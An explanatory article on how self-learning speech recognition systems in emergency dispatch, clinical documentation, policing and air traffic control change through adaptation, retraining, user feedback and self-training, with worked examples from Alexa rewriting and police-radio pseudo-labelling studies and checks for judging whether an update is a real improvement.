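# Self-learning speech systems in safety-relevant services: how to judge whether an update has made them better

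## What self-learning speech systems are and where safety depends on them

A speech system is software that transcribes speech or produces a translation, alert, summary or suggestion from it. Emergency call centres, ambulance crews, hospitals and police forces use or test these systems. Such services are safety-relevant because a wrong or missing output can contribute to injury or death, even if a person makes the final decision.

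Some suppliers call their systems self-learning, which means that data from a system's own use changes its later behaviour. The term doesn't specify what changes, how often, or whether anyone checks the result before it is used on a live call. Answering those questions requires some knowledge of the system's parts, because several of them can change separately.

### From a caller's voice to an alert

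Suppose a woman in Copenhagen calls 112 because her husband has collapsed. Her voice goes to a dispatcher and a computer at the same time. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a speech recogniser turns the audio into text, and a second program, a classifier, uses the text to predict whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software on live calls in 2018 and 2019. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous message appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the message or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

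The recogniser and the classifier are both models. A model is a mathematical function with many internal numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed in Bergen, Norway. The researchers started with a version of Whisper, OpenAI's general speech-to-text model, that their project had trained further on medical emergency calls. They then trained a text classifier on transcripts of 2,980 calls, 684 of them about patients with a stroke, and combined its output with that of a model built on hospital records and prescriptions. A combined probability above 0.5 counted as a stroke. On calls held back from training, the combination found 81% of the strokes and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the other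 calls. All the calls came from one centre, so these figures don't show how well the system would work in another city.

The 0.5 threshold is a setting that is separate from both models. Lowering it catches more strokes but also raises more false alarms, and an administrator can change it in a moment without retraining anything.

Many recognisers also attach a confidence score to each word, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the word is to be right. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the words scored at 0.8 are right. This score is separate from the classifier's probability, since a classifier can give a 0.9 probability of stroke even when the recogniser got the caller's words wrong. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency callers with Caribbean accents, relies on confidence scores to flag doubtful transcripts so that the dispatcher knows to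 listen to the audio.

Confidence scores give a dispatcher only limited help in spotting errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine speech recognition systems. Even with the most favourable threshold for each transcript, the scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the words they flagged were correct. A word that the recogniser drops has no score at all. Noise makes the problem worse. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a version of Whisper on sentences with noise louder than the voice, and 11% of the words and word fragments it produced were wrong yet scored above 0.7. Google Cloud warns developers in its reference page *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*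 that the confidence value is "not guaranteed to be accurate".

To measure the recogniser itself, engineers mostly use the word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speakers actually said, and a program counts how the machine's text departs from it:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions against 484 spoken words from police body-worn cameras, which is 157 errors, or 32.4%. The formula counts an error in a house number the same as an error in an "um", and *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) shows that the rate for a whole conversation can be a poor guide to accuracy on the symptoms. Safety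 depends more on critical errors, the ones that could change a safety-relevant action, such as a wrong address, dose or call sign.

### Four places where an error matters

Emergency dispatch has the widest range of products. Motorola Solutions' *Dispatcher Assist Suite* transcribes and translates 911 calls live, writes summaries, transcribes radio traffic and suggests next steps. Dispatchers in Snohomish County, Washington, are piloting an assistant that logs notes and addresses and suggests questions to ask, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. A wrong address can send an ambulance to the wrong street, and a missed cardiac arrest can delay resuscitation.

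*AI Special Project Final Report* (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024) describes ten pilots that the European Emergency Number Association organised with emergency centres. In Czechia, testers found transcripts with lines out of order and sentences that nobody had spoken. The software also failed to recognise Czech questions, which speakers can mark by intonation alone. *Dýchá* means "he is breathing" or, with a rising voice, "is he breathing?", so a transcript could record the call-taker's question as a statement that the patient is breathing. In the Basque Country, transcripts omitted large parts of hands-free calls from a vehicle. Results varied a good deal by product and task. The centre in Ludwigshafen, Germany, used another supplier's translation tool on 600 real calls, and its staff were highly satisfied.

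Speech recognition is attractive for clinical notes because a paramedic or doctor can keep both hands on the patient. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* describes the aim for ambulance crews as hands-free records that pass directly into the hospital's files, and lists sirens, crowded streets and echoing stairwells as obstacles. If the system transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", or drops the "no" from "no allergy to penicillin", the next clinician may act on a record that shows no sign of the mistake.

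Police use speech recognition for radio traffic, interviews and body-worn camera recordings. If one character in a licence plate is wrong, the plate may match somebody else's car, and officers may then stop a driver they wrongly believe is dangerous. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compares how well people and speech recognisers identify licence plates heard over degraded voice links, and gives credit for nearly correct answers because even a partial plate can help.

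Air traffic control depends on short, formulaic radio exchanges in which the controller gives an instruction and the pilot reads it back. A recogniser can fill in the controller's display from the spoken instruction, or compare the instruction with the read-back and warn of a mismatch. Simulators also use recognition to let trainee controllers talk to simulated aircraft, where a mistake does little harm. In live control, if the recogniser confuses a call sign or flight level, the display could show a clearance that no pilot received, or the controller could miss a read-back error they would otherwise have caught.

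### Five kinds of change behind similar words

A system can use machine learning without being self-learning. In their trial, Blomberg and colleagues used the same model as in their earlier study, and its training had finished before the trial began. It was a locked model, one that stays the same in use until someone deliberately replaces it.

Suppliers' wording seldom makes clear how a product changes after purchase. *Speech Recognition* (Cevoli, 2022), written for the speech company Speechmatics, uses the phrase "continuously updating software" for both a feature that lets customers add words and training on ever more audio without human transcripts, which had grown from 30,000 hours to 1.1 million. The first is adaptation and the second is the supplier's own training, and neither implies that a model alters itself during a customer's calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical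 calls* (Beekman, 2026) quotes the 2019 agreement for the city's dispatch system, which describes an application that "trains itself by listening to actual calls". That could mean a model that changes after every call or one that engineers retrain once a year from stored recordings.

The table lists the possibilities separately. Contracts differ, so the entries on approval and notice show what a buyer should expect if the contract doesn't cover those points.

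| Kind of change | What changes | When | Who approves it | Is the customer told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to one user or site | Word lists, speaker profiles, or a model trained further on the site's recordings | At set-up, and whenever someone adds words or recordings | The customer's administrator for word lists; usually the supplier for further training | Yes, for words it enters itself; perhaps not for profiles that build up automatically |
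| Periodic retraining by the supplier | The model's parameters, for one customer or for all | At each release | The supplier, and the customer if the contract gives it a say | Usually in release notes, which may omit what got worse |
| Continuous learning in use | Parameters or stored corrections in the live system | During ordinary use or soon after | Nobody approves each step; someone approved the method in advance | Rarely step by step, unless the supplier shares a log |
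| Replacement of an underlying model or setting | The recogniser, a translation service, a threshold, a noise filter, or the written instructions to a language model | At any time, sometimes on an outside company's timetable | The supplier, the outside company or an administrator | Uncertain, above all for outside components |
| Correction within a single call | The text on the screen; the system stays as it was | Within seconds | Nobody; the behaviour came with the installed version | The operator may see the words change |

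Replacement is the easiest to overlook, because people wouldn't think of it as learning. In Ludwigshafen, the software sometimes switched mid-call between similar languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian. During the pilot, the supplier updated it to let call-takers lock the language and added pre-set messages. Staff had asked for both changes and welcomed them. But the translations came from an external service. If that service's provider changed its model, the translations could change even if neither the emergency centre nor its supplier had done anything.

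"Self-correcting" properly describes a system that corrects itself within a call. A recogniser that works on live sound shows provisional words and revises them as more of the sentence arrives, so "fifty" may become "fifteen" when the caller goes on to give the street. One risk is that the dispatcher may already have acted on the first version of the text. These revisions don't change the system itself, so it can make the same mistake on the next call. A self-learning system uses what it has learned in later calls, and that can include wrong corrections.

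### What to ask the supplier first

The table raises a few questions that a buyer should ask about their own installation, because the same product may run differently for different customers.

1. Which of the five kinds of change can happen here, and which of them can we switch off?
2. Do our recordings, transcripts or staff corrections feed any of these changes, and do they affect other customers' systems as well as ours?
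3. What sets off a change: a date, a quantity of new data, an operator's edit, or an outside company's release?
4. Who can approve or refuse it, and which test results does that person see?
5. How much notice do we get, and does the notice cover thresholds, instructions and outside components?
6. For a call from last month, can you identify the version of every part that produced the output?
7. Do alerts and stored records use the provisional text or the final text?

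A supplier who says "It learns from every call" has not answered any of these questions. A useful follow-up is to ask whether the system could produce different output from the same recording a week later, with no announced release in between. If it could, the cause may be continuous learning or an unannounced replacement. Some models also vary a little from run to run without any change, and the supplier should be able to tell these cases apart.

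### When a newer version counts as better

An update is any change made after release that can alter the system's outputs. This includes everything in the table except correction within a call. An update counts as a verified improvement once someone has shown a gain on suitable, independently checked data, with no unacceptable regression.

A gain, in that definition, is measured against a baseline, which is the measured performance of the current version or of the service without the system. Data are suitable if they resemble the calls the service receives in their phone lines, accents and noise. Independent checking means that people have established what the callers said without relying on the system's output. A regression is a case, or a group of cases, that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

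The regression clause is there because a better total can hide new errors. Suppose that on 1,000 test calls, the old version gets the address right in 900 and the new one in 920. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old version's errors and made 30 new ones. If most of those 30 came from one district or from speakers with one accent, the service has become more dangerous for those callers. Only a call-by-call comparison of the two versions would reveal this.

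A newer version may perform worse for ordinary reasons. A supplier may retrain for its average customer, and an emergency centre is not typical. A change to one part can also harm another. In the body-worn camera work in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, adding neural speech enhancement, which is meant to clean up the sound, consistently increased transcription errors, and the final design leaves it out of transcription. Likewise, a new recogniser can make a classifier trained on the old one's transcripts less accurate, even if the new transcripts contain fewer mistakes. Repairs also need testing. In a trial in Trento, Italy, call-takers rated the transcription from Gladia, a supplier in the European pilots, poorly on about 2,500 emergency calls. Gladia reported that an update in October 2024 had resolved the errors found in the pilots, but the Trento trial had ended in September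 and so did not test it.

The hardest case is a model that is more accurate but does not improve the service. In the calls it processed, the Copenhagen software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. Yet in the randomised comparison, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the software's alerts and 90.5% when the software suppressed them, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than one alert in five concerned a real arrest, which may partly explain why dispatchers did not always act on them. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

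*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, not all of them of speech systems. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent outside data. Because the evidence from other centres is so limited, a centre that installs such a model will usually have to measure its own baseline before it can judge the first update.

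## How a system learns from its users, and what to check

Many updates to a self-learning system start with something a user did. A user who gets a wrong result may correct the text, repeat the request in other words, or give up. Developers can collect these reactions from ordinary use, which costs far less than paying people to transcribe recordings.

A user's correction contains, or seems to contain, the right answer. A repeated request only suggests what that answer might have been, and an abandoned request shows at most that something went wrong. Users seldom comment directly. In *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, Liu, Guo and colleagues found that about 93% of the feedback in unsatisfactory exchanges with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, was implicit, meaning that the developers had to infer it from users' behaviour.

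### When an edit is not a correction

Users' edits look like the safest material to learn from. Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023) tried them at Google in *The Gift of Feedback*, using text that people had dictated and then edited on their own devices. Each device held the audio, the recogniser's transcript and the final text, trained the model on them locally, and sent back only the resulting adjustments. This method is called federated learning.

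When the researchers trained the model on every edited example, it quickly became much worse. They attributed this to the many edits in which users had changed their minds rather than corrected an error. For example, someone might dictate "see you at six", which the recogniser transcribes correctly, and then change it to "see you at seven" because the plan has changed. Training on that pair teaches the model to write "seven" when the speaker says "six".

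The researchers then used only edits containing one of 241 words that the model was likely to get wrong, such as names newly in the news. On test sentences with those words, spoken by a synthetic voice, the WER fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. On general speech it rose from 4.4% to 4.6%. This was a small case of forgetting, in which a model loses earlier ability when it trains on new data. Averaging the new parameters with the old ones removed the rise in WER on general speech without losing the improvement on the 241 words. The update fixed every error on most words that appeared at least 100 times in training, but often only some of the errors on rarer words. An emergency centre might need years to collect 100 corrected calls that mention a particular farm track.

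*EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a captioning system for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Hearing participants correct the live captions of a speaker's voice. The system then composes short sentences containing the misrecognised words, the speaker reads them aloud, and the model trains on those recordings in under a minute. The training text is reliable because the speaker read from it, so the system doesn't have to infer what an edit meant. The method needs a willing speaker with time between conversations, so it could suit a paramedic who uses the same system every day, but not a member of the public who calls once.

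### How Alexa learned from repeated requests

Amazon has published a detailed account of a system that learns from repeated and abandoned requests. When users asked Alexa for the band Imagine Dragons, it sometimes heard "maj and dragons" and replied that it couldn't find them. Some users gave up, while others said the name more clearly and got their music. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, used the second group's words to repair the request for everyone. They proceeded as follows:

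1. They took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next.
2. They replaced the wording of each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "music, play, album: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of one request counted together.
3. They ended every session in either failure or success. It was a failure if the user interrupted with a word such as "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not carry out the request. Every other session counted as a success.
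4. They counted how often each request led to another request, to success or to failure, and turned the counts into probabilities.

The result is an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. An absorbing state is one that a session never leaves, which here means success or failure. For a request A, the system looks for the request B with the highest score:

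$$\text{score}(B) = N_{AB} \times P(\text{success} \mid B)$$

$N_{AB}$ is the average number of times that a session starting at A visits B. If sessions never loop back, this is simply the chance of getting from A to B. To calculate it, the system uses a matrix $Q$, which holds the probability of moving from each request to each other request in one step. $Q^2$ gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on, so adding up routes of every length gives

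$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and accounts for sessions that stay where they are. There were about a million interpretations, too many for this calculation in full, so the researchers followed routes of at most five steps. If A itself has the highest score, the system leaves it alone.

Suppose 10% of the people who make request A get what they want, 30% give up and 60% rephrase it as request B, which succeeds 90% of the time. A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the system rewrites A as B.

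The 54% is the share of people who started with A and succeeded by way of B, and it doesn't predict how well the rewrite will work. If everyone who says A wants B, the rewrite should succeed about 90% of the time, compared with the 64% who previously succeeded by either route. But the rewrite also gives B to the 30% who gave up without ever showing what they wanted, and to the 10% who succeeded with A and were content with it.

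In service, Alexa kept the rewrites in a lookup table that the system refreshed daily. When a transcript exactly matched a stored request, Alexa passed the replacement to the software that interprets requests. This is continuous learning in use, although only the stored corrections changed and the recogniser could go on mishearing the band's name.

Alexa made these replacements without asking the user, because the researchers thought asking for confirmation would be one more annoyance. Fan, Cho and colleagues took the same view in *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI* (2021), which extended rewriting to requests without an exact match and to individual users' habits. For example, "Play imagine" might mean John Lennon's song to one user and Ariana Grande's to another.

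### What Alexa's results measure

Ponnusamy and colleagues ran an A/B test on live requests with and without rewriting. Over more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the defect rate by over 30%. A defect was an exchange that a machine-learning model judged unsatisfactory to the user. The result therefore estimates how much less often users were dissatisfied, but doesn't show how many more requests Alexa understood correctly.

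The researchers also reported a win-loss ratio of 11.8, measured three months after release. They compared the results with and without each distinct rewrite, then divided the number of rewrites that made things significantly better by the number that made them significantly worse. About one in thirteen of the rewrites with a significant effect was harmful. Each rewrite counts once in this ratio, whatever its consequences, so a hospital system with 118 rewrites that repaired misspelt names and 10 that corrupted doses would also score 11.8.

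Annotators also checked 5,679 of the rewrites and found 93.4% accurate. One of the inaccurate ones changed a request for the album "Carter Five" to "Carter Four". The researchers suggest that the system learned this from users who had settled for "Carter Four" at a time when requests for "Carter Five" usually failed.

To catch such cases, Amazon added a check that ran every four hours and removed rewrites that seemed to make things worse. In *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2021) estimated from a sample of 921 that about 6.4% of distinct rewrites were bad. The check removed only about 12.9% of the bad ones. The researchers note that the figures would be higher if they weighted each rewrite by how often people used it. An automatic safeguard that relies on user feedback can still miss most of the distinct errors.

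Much therefore depends on the model that judges satisfaction. Liu and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 20,000 exchanges. Rewriting had reduced defects by 19.8% according to the model and by 17.1% according to the annotators. These figures are close, but the model and the annotators may still have flagged different exchanges. To allow a fair comparison, Alexa withheld the rewrite in 2% of the cases where it would otherwise have made one. Without such a group, a supplier can't easily tell whether the rewrites caused a rise in satisfaction.

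### How rewrites distort later feedback

Once a system acts on what it has learned, its actions affect the data it learns from next. In the worked example, 90% of the people who say A now succeed, because the system changes A to B. Suppose the rest give up and the log keeps only the user's words and the outcome. A now appears to be a good request, and nobody needs to rephrase it as B.

The next round of learning mixes older sessions, from before the rewrite, with newer ones. If *f* is the newer share, the scores become

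$$\text{score}(A) = 0.10(1-f) + 0.90f, \qquad \text{score}(B) = 0.54(1-f)$$

A overtakes B when *f* passes about 0.33. With three months of logs and steady traffic, that takes about a month. The system then drops a rewrite that was working, and A goes back to succeeding 10% of the time. Once enough new failures build up in the log, the system learns the rewrite again.

*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) identified this cycle in the earlier Alexa method. Treating every rewrite as the user's own words doesn't solve the problem, because a bad rewrite then makes a good request look faulty. For example, if Alexa changes "play la da dee" to "play lady" and the user stops the music, the failure counts against the original request.

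Their remedy is to record the rewrite as a separate step and weight it by the evidence. The model compares how often the request succeeds with and without the rewrite, and estimates the probability that the rewrite is better. It keeps the route through the rewrite in the calculation if that probability is high and suppresses it if the probability is low. The weight also depends on how closely the user's next request resembles the rewrite.

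On a test set of good and bad rewrites, the new model raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 27.45% relative to the old one. This measure combines the share of chosen rewrites that are good with the share of good rewrites that the model finds. As the researchers retrained both models on new feedback, the old model got worse and the new one improved. In a live test of nearly six weeks in six languages, the new model reduced defects by between 22.73% (German) and 31.22% (French) compared with the old one. An automatic judge again supplied the feedback, and Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that the new model inherits that judge's mistakes.

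They also name two limits that matter for smaller services. The model handles rare requests poorly because it has too few cases to compare. And if a popular rewrite suddenly becomes wrong, the system may need about as much negative feedback to unlearn it as it had previously received in positive feedback. For example, if a town renamed a street, a rewrite that had been right for years would become wrong, and many calls might fail before the system stopped using it.

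### Choosing a signal, or asking the user

What a system learns depends on which user reaction it treats as success. In *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), Song, Okafuji and colleagues placed a talking robot in a public space for 12 days, where it had over 1,400 encounters. As it talked to people, it learned to choose among six speaking styles that varied in speed and detail. The researchers compared three definitions of success: a good rating from the user, a conversation that reached a close, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each led the robot to favour different styles. A dispatch assistant that treated short calls as success could likewise learn to skip questions that a medical protocol requires.

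Training on more of what users say doesn't reliably improve a system. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied logs of written conversations with chatbots. They found that training on the content of users' complaints, as well as on whether users were pleased, improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Inexperienced users may also abandon a conversation because they don't know they can give feedback. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), these users often left chatbot conversations for that reason. A new call-taker may likewise ignore a poor transcript because nobody has shown them the correction button.

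Some systems let users help correct errors during a conversation. The assistant in *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025), which helps people with recipes and home repairs, asks a question beginning "Did you mean" before it changes anything. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that lets users explain an error in ordinary language and then repairs the text immediately. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) lets users correct the labels that show who is speaking. In a dispatch transcript, a wrong label could attribute a caller's "he is breathing" to the call-taker. Because these methods correct errors as the conversation happens, an emergency centre could use them without letting the system learn from its calls.

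### Why silence misleads in dispatch and clinical notes

The Alexa studies covered requests for things such as music, shopping and household devices. A listener notices a wrong song within seconds and has good reason to object. In a safety-relevant service, the same user reactions can have quite different causes.

| What the log shows | What a system might learn from it | What may really have happened |
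|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the transcript | The transcript was right | The call-taker was listening to the caller and never read it |
| The caller repeats an address | The first transcript was wrong | The call-taker asked again as a routine check |
| The call ends early | The caller was satisfied or gave up | The caller fainted, lost the signal or had to hide |
| The dispatcher closes an alert | The alert was false | An ambulance was already on its way |
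| A doctor rewrites a sentence | The recogniser misheard | The doctor preferred a medical term or added a finding |

The case in the first row is the most dangerous. Suppose a caller says "Mill Lane", the system writes "Hill Lane" and nobody notices. The ambulance goes to the wrong road, and the crew reports the mistake by radio, which may be logged in a different record. The call log still shows an address that nobody changed, so the call counts as a success under the Alexa rule, which defines success as the absence of failure. If the supplier then trains the recogniser on the transcript, the transcript becomes a pseudo-label, the system's own output used as if it were the correct answer.

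When clinical software records no edits to a note, it is hard to know why. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits from its analysis of editing times. Clinicians had probably used some of them unchanged, but they may have discarded others or corrected them later in the hospital's own record system. The researchers couldn't reliably tell these cases apart.

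Editing habits also differ between people. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words that individual physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in specialty and personal style may explain much of that range. A busy doctor may correct a wrong drug but leave a wrong date, and a model that learns from these edits would treat the date as correct.

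Not every edit points to an error. *The Gift of Feedback* found this with dictated messages, and clinicians have further reasons to change their notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 encounters and found that clinicians corrected facts but also added specialist detail, turned patients' expressions into medical terms and condensed the text. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* recorded a median of 50 words added to each note and none deleted. The software may have missed some of those words, and others may never have come up in the conversation. If a supplier trained the recogniser on the final notes as if they were transcripts, it would learn to write words that nobody had spoken.

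Even a carefully reviewed note is an imperfect reference for training. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to remember something that isn't on the page. Training on reviewed notes is therefore likely to correct visible mistakes better than omissions.

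Learning from repeated requests has another weakness in an emergency. In the worked example, the system learned only because 60% of users tried again. A caller who is choking or hiding from an intruder may not get a second attempt, so the system would learn least from the people in the greatest difficulty.

Common requests can also displace rare ones. Ponnusamy and colleagues warned in 2021 that a rewrite that helps most users may harm the rest. Suppose that most callers whose transcripts contain "Station Row" need Station Road. Changing "Station Row" to "Station Road" would save those callers time, but it would misdirect an ambulance for anyone who lives in Station Row. For an address, dose or call sign, the system should therefore show its suggestion next to the original words and let a person choose.

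### What to check before letting a system learn from its users

The first step is to ask the supplier for a list of every user action the system learns from and how it interprets each one. The entry for "no action" deserves the closest attention. The safe answer is that inaction counts as unknown until someone has listened to the recording. It also helps to ask how the system accounts for changes to the screen. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small interface changes can noticeably alter implicit feedback, and advises against relying on such feedback alone. For example, if a new layout hides the correction button, users will make fewer edits even though the transcripts are no better.

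The next thing to check is who reviews the feedback and whether they can hear the audio. Reviewers who see only corrected transcripts will never find the errors that everyone missed, so they also need a random sample of unedited ones. If they listen to the audio for 200 unedited transcripts and find critical errors in six, users left critical errors uncorrected in 3% of that sample. Someone in the service with enough clinical or local knowledge to judge should approve any learned correction to an address, dose or call sign before it goes live.

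The reviewers should also know where the feedback came from. Anyone who can influence what a system learns may deliberately give it false feedback, including outsiders and staff with a grievance. The supplier should be able to trace a learned change to its sources, limit how much any one person or account can contribute, and remove the change if the feedback proves false.

The last thing to check is whether the log records the system's influence on each call. It should hold the recogniser's original words, any change the system made, the version or rule responsible, what appeared on the screen and what the user did next. You can test this by asking the supplier to show all five for a recent call in which the system changed something. The log should cover alerts in the same way. If the system suggests a stroke and the dispatcher then codes the call as a stroke, the code partly reflects the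 suggestion, so later training shouldn't count it as independent confirmation unless a hospital diagnosis or another outside source supports it.

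## How a system learns from its own transcripts, and what to check

A supplier can also retrain a recogniser without using reactions from users, by having it transcribe a stock of recordings and then training it on those transcripts as if they were correct. Engineers call this self-training, and they use it because human transcription is expensive. Police radio in one US city produced over 91 million audio files in three years (Chaparala, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*), too many to transcribe by hand.

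### One round of self-training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The current model transcribes recordings for which no human transcript exists.
2. A filter discards the doubtful transcripts, usually those with low confidence scores.
3. The supplier trains the model on the remaining transcripts, which now serve as pseudo-labels. Engineers often distort the sound at this stage but keep the pseudo-label that the model produced from the clean recording.
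4. The retrained model replaces the old one and transcribes the recordings for the next round.

Supervised retraining differs from self-training in the first two steps. People listen to the recordings and write down the words, so the labels can differ from the model's own transcripts, which are the only labels in self-training.

Some systems adapt temporarily to a single recording or a small batch. *Unsupervised Online Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, 2024) distinguishes this test-time adaptation from continual learning, which has to preserve what the model learned earlier. A buyer should ask whether the system discards the adjustment when a call ends, because if it does, an error in that call can't affect the next one.

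In many experiments, one model (the "teacher") transcribes the recordings and another (the "student") trains on those transcripts. A larger or better-informed teacher can correct some of the student's errors, but it also passes on its own errors.

### How a filter can keep more errors than correct transcripts

Suppose callers say "Mill Lane" 1,000 times in a year, and the recogniser writes "Hill Lane" in 700 of those cases. A confidence filter keeps 350 of the 700 wrong transcripts and 180 of the 300 correct ones. The system then trains on the remaining 530 transcripts, 66% of which wrongly label "Mill Lane" as "Hill Lane".

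The filter did prefer correct transcripts, since it kept 60% of them and only 50% of the wrong ones. But there were so many errors to begin with that it reduced their share only from 70% to 66%. If *e* is the model's error rate on a word, and the filter keeps a share $k_w$ of the wrong transcripts and $k_c$ of the correct ones, then

$$\text{wrong share of labels} = \frac{e\,k_w}{e\,k_w + (1-e)\,k_c}$$

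The wrong labels are in the minority only if $k_w/k_c$ is below $(1-e)/e$. For Mill Lane that limit is 3/7, so a filter that keeps 180 correct transcripts must keep fewer than 180 of the 700 wrong ones. For a word that the model gets wrong 5% of the time, 95% of the labels are correct even without a filter. Self-training is therefore more dangerous the more often the model gets a word wrong.

The next round may be worse. Suppose the retrained model writes "Hill Lane" 750 times and is now more confident about it, so the filter keeps 60% of right and wrong transcripts alike. Then 75% of the labels are wrong. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the term confirmation bias for this process, in which wrong pseudo-labels reinforce the model's errors. If the test recordings contain a million words, 50 more errors on one street would raise the overall WER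 by only 0.005 percentage points.

The example assumes that the model makes the same mistake each time. If it wrote a different wrong name on every call, the errors would partly cancel out in training. But errors caused by an accent or an unfamiliar name tend to repeat, and Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pseudo2Real* that confidence filtering can't correct such patterns. They tested self-training on English spoken with ten African accents. With Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, pseudo-labels reduced the average WER from 106.5% to 89.3%, but the WER for Yoruba speakers rose from 94.8% to 112.3%. (A WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.)

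Filtering by confidence barely changed that average, and for Hausa speakers it left the WER higher than before any training. The larger Whisper Small improved on all ten accents without a filter, but with a filter its WER for Hausa speakers rose from 60.6% to 78.3%. This may be because a filter discards the most recordings from the speakers whom the model transcribes least accurately, leaving little of their speech to learn from.

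Lin and colleagues' own remedy uses human transcripts from other accents. They train one copy of the model on those transcripts and another on pseudo-labels for the same recordings, then subtract the parameters of the second copy from those of the first:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{human}} - \theta_{\text{pseudo}}$$

The difference $\tau$ represents the effect of pseudo-labels on a model. Adding a scaled $\tau$ to a model trained on pseudo-labels for a new accent partly reverses the damage. With Whisper Tiny, this cut the average WER from 89.3% to 57.7%, and the WER for Yoruba speakers fell to 61.3%. The method needs no human transcripts for the new accents, but it does need some for other accents.

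### When self-training helps

Self-training helps when most pseudo-labels are correct and the recordings contain something the model can still learn. A model may recognise a word in a clear recording but miss it in a noisy one. Training on a distorted copy of the clear recording, with the correct label, teaches it to recognise the word in noise. The model also learns from the recordings how a service's radio channel sounds and which phrases are common on it.

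Chaparala and colleagues tested self-training on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago, with about 24 hours of training audio from each city. The table gives the results for Qwen3-ASR, the more accurate of their two general speech models.

| Pseudo-labels used in training | WER in Baltimore | WER in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.1% | 34.4% |
| Nearly all | 36.0% | 31.5% |
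| Those that passed a confidence filter | 35.6% | 31.5% |
| Those that a language model found plausible | 35.0% | 30.5% |
| Those with a WER of at most 20%, judged against human transcripts | 32.8% | 27.0% |

The confidence filter discarded less than two hours of audio in each experiment, although more than a third of the words in a typical set of pseudo-labels were wrong. The language model did better. It judged whether an officer or dispatcher in that city might plausibly have said the words in each transcript. The last row shows how much more a nearly perfect filter could achieve, but that filter requires transcribing the recordings by hand.

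A plausibility check is especially weak on addresses. It can reject "life coach records" as nonsense on a police channel, but it would accept "send a unit to Hill Lane" if Hill Lane exists, even if the speaker named a different street. Some of the most improved transcripts show a related problem. In one, the speaker said "2471", the original model wrote "it is your 1st time i", and the retrained model wrote "2475". The new transcript contains fewer errors, but a dispatcher would be more likely to mistake it for what the speaker said.

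Between the first and third rounds, the WER fell by only about 1% in relative terms in both cities. The language model accepted more transcripts each round, and the WER of those it accepted rose from 33.4% to 36.6% in Baltimore and from 28.9% to 33.1% in Chicago. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that the transcripts may have come to look more plausible without becoming more accurate.

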